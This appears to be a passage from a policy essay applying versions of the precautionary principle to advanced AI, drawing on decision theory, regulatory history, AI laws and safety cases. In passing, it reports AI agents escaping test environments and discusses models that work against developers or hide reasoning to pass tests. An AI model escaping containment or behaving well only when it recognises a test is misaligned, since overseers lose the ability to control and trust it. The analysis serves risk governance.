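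Thierer, Jones and Bostrom all help her look for one. But once she cites lost cures or longer lives, she is offering the justification that the "why not?" defence was supposed to make unnecessary, and other people can question her figures. Suppose the 10% risk is a risk of extinction. On Jones's model with γ at 2, she shouldn't build AI that only makes people richer, but she should if it also doubles their lifespans. On Bostrom's model, she should launch at once if safety research would cut the risk by only a tenth each year, but wait more than a year and a half if the research would halve the risk each year. So she needs to say which of these she believes and why, and why she should be the one to decide.

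## The precautionary principle as a rule for deciding

Jones and Bostrom both need a figure for the risk of extinction, and nobody has a reliable one. Supporters of the precautionary principle think people can decide sensibly without one, but the two best-known versions of the principle set quite different rules for doing so.

### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the milder version at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this version, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The rule still allows a government to ignore a threat for other reasons, such as the remedy costing too much.

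The Wingspread statement of 1998 says that people should take precautions against any threat of harm to human health or the environment. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent and calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. It also says that decision-makers should examine every alternative, including not going ahead. A company that trained an advanced AI in secret would fail to meet the openness requirement, however good its evidence of safety was.

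The Rio version excludes at least one position in the debate about AI, although critics call it trivial because they think everyone already agrees that people can act without absolute proof. Thierer wrote in 2014 that officials should wait for clear evidence of actual harm, which would break the Rio rule.

### What every version has to specify

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that all versions of the principle share a structure. If an activity could cause a certain kind of harm, and there is enough evidence of a link between the two, then people should apply a certain remedy. The last column below fills in these parts with an invented example for AI.

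| Part | Rio | Wingspread | A version for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Human extinction |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established | A credible account of how it could happen |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent | No more capable systems until independent reviewers judge the risk low enough |

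The parts depend on one another. Fairly weak evidence might justify making companies report dangerous experiments, but most people would want much stronger evidence before supporting a worldwide ban. The economist Alan Randall, whose work the encyclopedia describes, also prefers remedies that produce new evidence while they protect people. A pause does this if researchers use it to test existing models rather than simply wait.

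Ethics Unwrapped doubts that AI meets the evidence condition, because experts disagree strongly about the danger. That seems to set the condition too high. If the experts all agreed that a catastrophe was coming, nobody would need a principle for acting without proof. The philosopher David Resnik asks only that a threat be plausible. Scientists can judge this by whether the threat fits what they know and whether anything similar has happened. By that standard, the escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 make it more plausible that people could lose control of a stronger system, though they don't show that such a system would kill anyone.

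The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be. A company that has to show its AI is safe has a reason to study the dangers, but it may prefer not to study them if its AI counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

### Sunstein's objection

The best-known objection is that strong versions of the principle forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. Sunstein (2002) makes this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

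One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The government was considering whether to cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit would kill more than 100 people a year, so the strong principle seems to require the new one. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates ranging from one death for every $7 million a regulation costs to one for every $50 million. At one death per $7 million, the new limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year. It might also lead people to switch to private wells, which contain even more arsenic. So the principle forbids the new limit as well.

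A ban on advanced AI could have similar effects. It might deprive people of cures they would otherwise have had, and if one country ignored the ban, the world might get a more dangerous AI than the one it had banned. Sunstein thinks the principle looks workable only when people overlook some of the dangers.

Defenders reply, according to the encyclopedia, that he is attacking a rule hardly anyone holds. Most versions require a serious threat, and in real cases the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. For AI, this reply works well against the argument from lost benefits. Delaying a cure by ten years is terrible for the people who die waiting, but it doesn't cause extinction, so a principle that covers only extinction can forbid the AI and allow the ban. The reply is much weaker if the danger of not building the AI is that somebody else will build one that could also kill everyone.

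### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claims that nobody can reasonably apply any version of the principle to decisions that may be fatal. The stronger of his two proofs concerns a fairly modest rule: choose the option less likely to be fatal if the outcomes are equally bad, neither chance is negligible, and the chances differ enough.

Peterson argues that this rule conflicts with the idea that people may sometimes make trade-offs. Suppose one AI design has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure one rare disease, while another has a 3% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure nearly all diseases. If a gap of two percentage points is large enough to matter, the precautionary rule requires the safer design, however many diseases the other would cure. But anyone who allows trade-offs must accept the riskier design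 in some such case, so no rule can satisfy both demands.

Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, replies that Peterson assumes too much, because people who take precaution seriously may think there is no common scale for weighing a catastrophe against ordinary benefits. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that rejecting a common scale doesn't solve their problem. His version of the proof doesn't assume that people can compare all values, or even all probabilities. It needs just one pair of options in which the noticeably riskier one is acceptable.

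So a defender of the strict rule has to reject every such trade. That would be absurd for ordinary fatal risks, since people reasonably accept a slightly more dangerous road to reach a better job. It is less absurd for human extinction, and some people would gladly reject all such trades there. The proof doesn't show that they are irrational, but they can't also claim to be weighing harms against benefits.

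Allowing for small risks is also difficult. Without some allowance, the tiniest increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that versions with such allowances break other conditions that he thinks any good rule should meet. Two simple allowances illustrate the difficulty. If a company may ignore any increase of a tenth of a percentage point, it can build a hundred models that each add that much and end up with a risk of nearly 10%. If instead it may accept any total risk below 1%, it can raise the risk from zero to 0.99% for a slightly better phone, but can't raise it from 0.99% to 1.01% to end world poverty.

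### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Some philosophers try to defend the principle by specifying when it applies. They often start with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin doesn't require probabilities, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is 1 higher, even though its best outcome is 8 lower.

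Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, recommends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with much confidence.
2. People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

People will disagree most about Gardiner's condition that they should care little for the extra gains from advanced AI. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer could accept it, since on some of Jones's assumptions even infinite wealth adds little to wellbeing. But Bostrom hopes for far longer lives, and a woman who will otherwise die soon cares a great deal about that. She may also find the guaranteed minimum unacceptable, since for her it means dying when expected.

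The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks maximin is unnecessary. When we don't know how likely the outcomes are, he suggests treating them as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average result, which gives the same advice as maximin in Gardiner's cases. Hansson calls this kind of reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy" because it treats the world as a casino where the odds are known. If the only outcomes considered were extinction from AI and survival, Bognar's rule would give extinction a 50% chance, which would be a strange conclusion to draw from not knowing the odds.

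### Steel's test of consistency

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly. He requires any version of the principle to be consistent, so it must not recommend against its own remedy. It must also be efficient, which means choosing the cheapest of the remedies that pass that test. To find a suitable version, he sets a safety target, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that doesn't make the principle forbid its own remedy.

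If the target is to prevent human extinction, the standard of evidence must be higher than somebody being able to imagine a way for it to happen. Otherwise the principle would forbid both advanced AI and a ban on AI, since somebody can imagine the ban starting a nuclear war. If we demand a credible scientific account instead, the danger from AI may still qualify while the danger from a carefully designed ban does not. If a particular ban really might start a nuclear war, perhaps because governments planned to enforce it by bombing data centres, we should look for another remedy. And if licences for the largest training runs would protect people just as well as a ban on all AI research, Steel's test of efficiency favours the licences.

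This answers the paralysis objection well, but it makes the principle depend on detailed judgements about politics and technology. Two people could follow Steel's method carefully and still disagree about whether a ban on AI would be more dangerous than the AI.

### The argument from ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a much stricter rule. If people suspect that an action could severely damage public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it. The paper limits the rule to what it calls ruin, where a whole system is at risk of total failure, to prevent paranoia and paralysis.

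Ruin differs from other losses because a large average gain can't make up for it. If a gambler stakes all his money on every bet, with a 99% chance of doubling it and a 1% chance of losing it, each bet has a large expected gain. But after 100 bets, there is about a 63% chance that he has nothing left and no way to win it back. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% risk of extinction, developers who approved each one because its expected benefits were large would be gambling in the same way.

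The argument is strong against taking the same risk repeatedly but weaker against a single risk, especially if doing nothing is dangerous too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asteroids, wars and plagues together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Over 1,000 years, that comes to about 63%. An AI that brought a one-off risk of 10% and then removed all those dangers would make ruin less likely. But ten more years without it would add only about one percentage point of risk. If researchers could use those years to cut the danger from AI by more than that, someone who wanted only to avoid ruin should wait.

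### How improbable is improbable enough?

No one can prevent every conceivable disaster, so people need a way to decide which ones to ignore. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

Price compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Under this pressure, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman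 they thought the risk was about one in 100.

Price suggests using commercial aviation to set a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens our species. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which gives roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

This limit is far below any estimate that worried researchers give, so it would rule out advanced AI for now. But Price doesn't derive it from his principle, and it doesn't account for the benefits. Under the earlier formula, people should build only if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). A limit of one in 10 million therefore makes sense only if extinction is about 10 million times as bad as missing the benefits of AI. Someone who counts all future generations might well believe that, but Bostrom doesn't when he counts only people now alive.

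Taking a risk seriously is different from refusing to run it. If a precaution costs *C* and removes the whole risk of a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss, *p*, is more than *C*/*L*. The threshold is lower for a cheap precaution, so a very small *p* could justify paying for safety research without justifying a halt to AI development. Price's argument against *Nature* is about whether to pay attention to the risk, which takes little effort, and on that point it is convincing.

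He also asks experts who dismiss the danger to consider how likely they are to be mistaken. Suppose a scientist has an argument that AI can't cause extinction, and is 99% sure it is sound. If it is unsound, she thinks the risk is 10%. Her overall estimate should be 1% of 10%, or one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Price's limit. But the same reasoning could make almost any imagined disaster seem worth preventing, so it needs a test of evidence like Resnik's. Price relies partly on expertise, noting that the people worried about AI include some of the leading scientists in the field.

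### Waiting to learn

People can often put off a decision until they know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice may be irreversible and people can expect to learn more later, keeping options open has a value of its own. So even someone with no special fear of risk has a reason to be cautious.

Suppose a society can build an AI now or study it for a year first. Building now is worth 20 if the AI is safe and −200 if it isn't (the numbers are invented). The study will reveal whether the AI is safe, but the delay halves the benefit of a safe one. If the AI turns out to be dangerous, nobody builds it.

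| Choice | If the AI is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | −200 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 10 | 0 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the AI is dangerous, building now is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 200*p*, or 20 − 220*p*. Waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*). The advantage of waiting is the difference between them:

10(1 − *p*) − (20 − 220*p*) = 210*p* − 10.

Waiting is therefore better when *p* is more than 10/210, or about 4.8%. Building now is better than never building as long as *p* is below about 9.1%. So at a risk of 7%, a developer who considers only those two options will build, for an expected gain of 4.6, when waiting would have given her an expected gain of 9.3. People debating whether to build AI or ban it for ever can easily overlook the option of waiting.

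Maximin has trouble here too, because it can't distinguish between waiting and never building, which both have a worst result of 0. A related rule, minimax regret, can distinguish between them. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best one available, and the rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. That figure is 200 for building now, 20 for never building and 10 for waiting, so the rule favours waiting. Some economists prefer it as a version of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

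The example assumes that a year's study would settle the question, which is very optimistic. Suppose instead that researchers would recognise every safe AI but catch only 80% of the dangerous ones. Waiting is then the best choice when the risk is between about 5.9% and 20%. Above 20%, nobody should build the AI even if it passes the tests. If researchers would catch only half of the dangerous ones, waiting is never the best choice, and people should build at once if the risk is below 9.1% and not at all if it is higher. A pause to study AI is therefore worthwhile only if the study is likely to be reliable.

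People also disagree about *p*, and Stewart considers a way of deciding that allows for this. It first keeps every option that has the best average result on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. A more cautious rule, such as maximin, then chooses among these. In the original example, suppose reasonable experts put the risk anywhere from 2% to 20%. Building now is best on the low estimates and waiting is best on the rest, so both are kept. Maximin then picks waiting, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −200. But if no reasonable expert put the risk above 4%, building now would be the only option left.

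This method lets people make trade-offs and still gives precaution a role, without using one rule for both. The outcome then depends on whose estimates count as reasonable, which AI companies should presumably not decide alone.

### If a rival might build first

So far we have assumed that the society can stop the AI by deciding not to build it. Now suppose that if the developer doesn't build it first, a rival will build the same AI this year with probability *r*. The payoffs are totals for the whole world, so they don't depend on who builds the AI.

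If the rival builds, waiting achieves nothing, and the world gets the gamble worth 20 − 220*p* anyway. If the rival doesn't, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) as before. Waiting therefore has an advantage only in the second case, which has a probability of 1 − *r*, and on average its advantage is

(1 − *r*)(210*p* − 10).

With a risk of 10%, waiting has an advantage of 11 if there is no rival, 5.5 if a rival is 50% likely to build, and 1.1 if the rival is 90% likely to. The advantage reaches zero only when the rival is certain to build (*r* = 1). So in this example, a developer who argues that a rival will build the same thing anyway needs to be certain of it, and even then she has shown only that building is no worse than waiting.

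The result changes if the rival is more careless. If the rival's AI would carry a 15% risk and the developer's 10%, building first is worth −2, while a world where the rival builds is worth −13. The advantage of waiting is then 11 − 22*r*, so waiting is better only if *r* is below one half. This is the strongest form of the case for careful developers, and it doesn't require certainty.

That case also assumes that the rival stops once someone else has built the AI. If the rival builds its own anyway, and the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and the world's payoff falls to −31.7. The table gives the average advantage of waiting in all three situations. Negative values mean that building first is better.

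| Chance that the rival builds this year | Equally risky rival, which building first would stop | Riskier rival, which building first would stop | Riskier rival, which would carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 0 | 14.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | −8.8 | 17.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | 18.7 |

In the last column, waiting becomes more attractive as a rival becomes more likely, because a second AI adds danger without adding any benefit. A developer who wants to build first to protect people from a careless rival therefore has to explain how her AI would stop the rival's. Using it to disable the other project would itself be dangerous, and people in the rival's country would have good reason to fear it. If she plans to set a good example, the rival may copy the technology and leave out the safeguards.

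### Precaution as a reason to race

In principle, someone could use precaution as a reason for building first. Similarly, in one of Sunstein's examples, precaution seems to require the US Navy both to suspend exercises that may harm whales and other sea mammals and to continue them, because suspending them might leave the country less prepared for war. Amodei also gives a possible disaster as a reason to go ahead when he warns that holding back would put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

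We can't dismiss this argument just because its conclusion is unwelcome. A rival's AI is a threat, and the principle isn't limited to threats from one's own activities. But if a credible chance of catastrophe is reason enough for a developer to stop a rival's project, it should be reason enough to stop her own. A strong version of the principle therefore forbids both building and letting the rival build, and Steel would reject it as inconsistent. To justify building first, the developer has to compare the two risks, so she needs estimates of *p* and *r* like anyone else.

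Different precautionary rules also set different limits. With the riskier rival that would give up, average payoffs favour building first if *r* is above one half. If only the chance of catastrophe matters, the developer's 10% is weighed against 15% of *r*, which favours waiting until *r* reaches two thirds. Maximin favours neither choice once there is any chance that a rival will build, because the worst outcome of both waiting and building is then a catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions for using maximin aren't met here anyway, because no choice guarantees an acceptable minimum.

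### Precaution when somebody will build it anyway

If a rival is certain to build an equally risky AI, a developer can't protect anyone just by waiting, but she can still affect how dangerous the AI is. In the example, each percentage point of risk she removes is worth 2.2, because it replaces a 1% chance of −200 with a 1% chance of 20. If she could cut her own risk from 10% to 9% by giving up benefits worth 1, she should do it. When AI is inevitable, the precautionary question is therefore how to build it rather than whether to build it.

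But many precautions take time. If she spends six months on tests and her rival finishes in five, her tests protect nobody from the rival's AI. She would do better to look for precautions that are quick or that rivals would also adopt.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed one way of doing this, called differential technological development. Since people may not be able to stop a technology for ever, he suggested trying to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues described several kinds of technology worth speeding up. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as better methods of controlling AI would. Some defend people against it, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws before attackers can use them. Others replace it with something less risky, as Sharpe hopes AI tools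 could replace AGI.

The idea can fit the precautionary principle. Under Wingspread, people should examine all the alternatives, which may include a safer technology. According to LSE's *Risky Business*, Rupert Read and his co-authors also think the principle can lead people to ban things, do more research or choose one technology over another.

Its main attraction is that it can work even if nobody stops. If researchers published a method that cut the risk from 10% to 8% for whoever built the AI, the method would be worth 4.4 in the example however likely the rival was to build, whereas waiting loses its advantage as *r* approaches 1. This gives people who believe AI is inevitable a particularly strong reason to support safety research and share it with competitors.

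In practice, it is hard to know what to speed up. Dafoe pointed out how hard it is to predict where a technology will lead, and safety research can itself speed up the race. For example, safety researchers helped develop a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. This made chatbots better behaved but also much more useful, which helped start the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT. Protective technologies may also arrive too late if nobody slows the dangerous ones, as would happen if a safety method took ten years to develop and the AI it was needed for arrived in five.

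Slowing a dangerous technology usually takes cooperation. Bengio notes that a perfectly coordinated world could simply apply the precautionary principle. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that such a world wouldn't absolutely need to know how to control AI, because it could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI.

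Under the principle, a treaty that some countries might break could still make waiting the right choice for those that keep it. In the example with an equally risky rival, waiting has the advantage if the agreement leaves any chance that the rival holds back. With the riskier rival, waiting has the advantage if the agreement brings the chance that the rival builds below 50%. A real agreement would have to lower that chance further if people could learn little by waiting, or if a rival's AI were far more dangerous.

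The value of *r* also depends on who is deciding. For one company, it may be close to 1. If all the governments that could build advanced AI act together, it is the chance that somebody cheats. A company applying the principle may therefore conclude that stopping alone is useless, while governments applying it may conclude that they should stop together.

It can also require the company to help governments do so, for example by supporting inspections or publishing evidence of danger. Under the Rio Declaration, states must take precautions "according to their capabilities". If we apply the same standard to everyone, an engineer who can't stop AI by resigning is obliged to do less than a government that could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and the government can't excuse inaction on the grounds that it is powerless.

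## What precaution has achieved and cost in law and regulation

The European Union's treaties have included the precautionary principle since 1992 but don't define it. Officials have had to apply it in decisions about beef, pesticides and chicken feed. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how they should do so.

Officials first ask scientists to evaluate the danger as fully as they can. The principle applies only if the scientists find reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable, and may choose to do nothing. If they act, they must compare the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of not acting, including non-financial ones, and give health more weight than economic interests. They must also treat similar risks alike, partly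 so that governments can't use the principle as an excuse to keep out foreign goods.

The measure must also be proportional to the level of protection officials want. It shouldn't aim at zero risk, and officials should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well. But the Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

Finally, officials must keep studying the danger and review the measure as they learn more. The measure has no fixed end date and can stay in place while the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which set conditions for lifting a ban, was closer to this approach than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

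The Commission puts a lighter burden of proof on producers than Wingspread does. A company that wants to sell a medicine, pesticide or food additive must first show that the product is safe. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to show the danger. Officials can shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

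### How much evidence a ban needs

Farmers used to give animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, which could make a related human medicine useless. The EU's scientific committee thought the evidence didn't justify a ban. The member governments banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed anyway, and two drug companies challenged the ban, as Down To Earth's *Drugged by chicken* (2002) explains. One was Pfizer, which made virginiamycin.

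The Court of First Instance (2002) upheld the ban. It ruled that governments don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious the harm would be. But they can't rely on scientifically unverified conjecture or "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" (quoted in *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case). They can also reject their committee's advice, provided they give scientific reasons of comparable quality.

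Denmark had banned virginiamycin a year before the rest of the EU. Frank Aarestrup and his colleagues reported in 2001 that the share of one common gut bacterium in Danish chickens that was resistant to the drug fell from 66% in 1997 to 34% in 2000. A World Health Organization panel estimated that ending the use of antibiotics to speed growth had raised the cost of producing a pig by about 1%. The ban clearly reduced the hazard at a low cost, but it was much harder to tell whether fewer people had fallen ill, and nobody can say how many lives it saved.

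By the court's standard, a European government could probably restrict AI systems that might break out of their test environments, because OpenAI has documented several escapes. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to defend, because the step from an escape to human extinction depends on systems that nobody has built, and a company could call that step conjecture. But the Commission notes that judges overturn such decisions only for a manifest error or an abuse of power, so governments would have considerable discretion.

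### Late warnings and false alarms

The best-known defence of precaution is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, described 14 hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. For most of them, credible warnings came long before governments acted. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The report cites a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and spent €19 billion less on clean-up and compensation.

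The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* covered hazards whose harm was already well known. Such a sample can show that waiting for proof is sometimes disastrous, but not how often early warnings turn out to be right. To answer critics who raised this, the second volume, published in 2013, included a review of false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They collected 88 claims that regulators had acted against a minor or nonexistent danger, and accepted only four. In most of the others, they concluded that the risk was real, that scientists hadn't settled the question, or that regulators had never acted on the alarm.

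The four were saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize and the American swine flu scare of 1976. During the swine flu scare, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

The review's share of false alarms, four in 88 or about 5%, doesn't apply to precautions in general, because Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about regulation, not from a list of everything regulators had restricted. Cases that scientists haven't settled may also turn out to be false alarms. Tickner had taken part in the Wingspread conference, so he wasn't a neutral judge, though critics can check his reasons case by case. Still, the review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable.

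In a 2005 study, James Hammitt and four colleagues compared regulation in Europe and the United States without hand-picking cases. They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and judged which side regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. Europe had become modestly stricter relative to the United States since about 1990, but the most common pattern among the risks was no change in relative strictness.

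So putting the principle in a treaty didn't make Europe much more cautious overall. That gives reason to doubt predictions that a precautionary approach to AI would stifle all technology, or that it would protect people from everything. But Hammitt and his colleagues measured how strict the rules were, not whether they saved lives.

### What shutdowns have cost

The drawbacks of precaution are easiest to measure when a government suddenly stops something useful. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's reactors closed one after another, and most stayed closed while regulators wrote stricter standards for restarting them. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

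Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects in Japan's 21 largest cities. They compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, and estimated how much less electricity people used and how many more died in cold weather. They concluded that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. These cities had only 28% of the population, so the total would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country had responded in the same way. They put the deaths caused by the evacuation at about 1,200, and projections of eventual deaths from radiation were much lower.

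Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and set dates for closing the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from the extra coal killed an estimated 1,100 people annually. The published version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The large revision is a reason not to rely on any one figure. Even so, they concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the phase-out worthwhile.

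These economists chose shutdowns that were abrupt and left good records, so their cases are no more typical of precaution than the agency's are. They could also count deaths from cold and coal far more easily than deaths from accidents that didn't happen. But both studies measure what people use instead after a shutdown, and supporters of a halt to AI should take that seriously. Germany replaced much of the lost electricity with coal power, which was more dangerous in ordinary use. A halt by careful AI developers could do similar harm if it merely sent their customers to careless ones.

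We can learn more from medicines than from either shutdown about rules that make a company prove its product is safe before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that a sedative called thalidomide was safe, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies. Congress tightened the rules in 1962.

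In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had since fallen by more than half. He thought patients lost more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Part of the fall probably had other causes, since the number also fell in Britain. Still, making companies prove safety evidently slows useful products as well as dangerous ones.

### What AI laws require

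Few AI laws regulate powerful models like medicines. The important differences are what the developer must show and whether it must do so before or after release.

| Law | What the developer must do | When | Must it prove safety first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Show that the system meets set requirements | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, though often by its own assessment |
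| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and document how | Before release and afterwards | Partly, since it needs no approval |
| California's SB 53 | Publish its safety rules and a summary of its risk assessments | By the time of release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | From January 2027 | No |

The EU AI Act therefore shifts the burden of proof most clearly for systems that might wrongly reject a job applicant, and less clearly for those that might escape human control. A developer of one of the most powerful models must produce evidence about its dangers, but doesn't have to wait for the Commission to agree that the model is safe. If the Commission thinks the risk is too high, it is up to the Commission to act. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

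California's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models with enormous computing power. After release, they must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. They must also follow their own published rules. But a company whose rules allowed it could report a substantial risk and release the model anyway, so it would be misleading to call this disclosure law precautionary.

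New York came closer to a precautionary law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, followed California's approach instead, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits. Audits make it harder for a company to hide problems, but they shift the burden of proof only if the company must pass one before going ahead.

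OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the Californian and European laws. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. TensorFeed says OpenAI's wider safety rules go beyond what the law requires, so the company could presumably weaken the extra parts legally. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause.

No federal law fills the gap. The voluntary White House accord includes no penalties or government certification system, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory safety rules based on what a model can do. Such rules would shift the burden of proof to developers only if developers had to wait for their evidence to be accepted before going ahead.

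### Safety cases

A developer can carry that burden with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. A long list of test results is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why a model that passed those tests would be safe in use.

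Apollo Research, one of four organisations that OpenAI has let in to assess its models, is examining claims that could form part of such an argument. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

1. Training didn't reward the model for working against its developers.
2. Demanding tests don't provoke it to do so.
3. It hasn't tried to during use inside the company.
4. If it planned to, people could detect its reasoning.

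An argument like this is only as strong as its weakest necessary part. For example, if a model can conceal its reasoning, it may behave well in tests only because it recognises them as tests.

Other industries have used safety cases for decades. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Britain then shifted the burden of proof to offshore operators, who may not run a platform until the regulator accepts their safety case.

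But a safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's recent safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a plane with a 30-year record must be safe. An AI company has no such record to rely on, but it may be even more eager to conclude that its product is safe.

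On 28 September 2026, a few days before it resumed training its most capable models, OpenAI proposed requiring this kind of argument at an earlier stage. Its proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, though OpenAI acknowledges that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Requiring the documents this early matters because OpenAI's agents have escaped during training and testing, before any release.

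*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes a fairly detailed proposal. The documents must cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team that wrote them then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The senior people who review the case include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time, training stops automatically.

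Under these rules OpenAI would have to justify continuing, and one reviewer's doubts would be enough to stop it. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, so the company would still be judging itself. Outside auditors would get enough access to check the argument, but no veto. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. No law requires either, and OpenAI could drop both.

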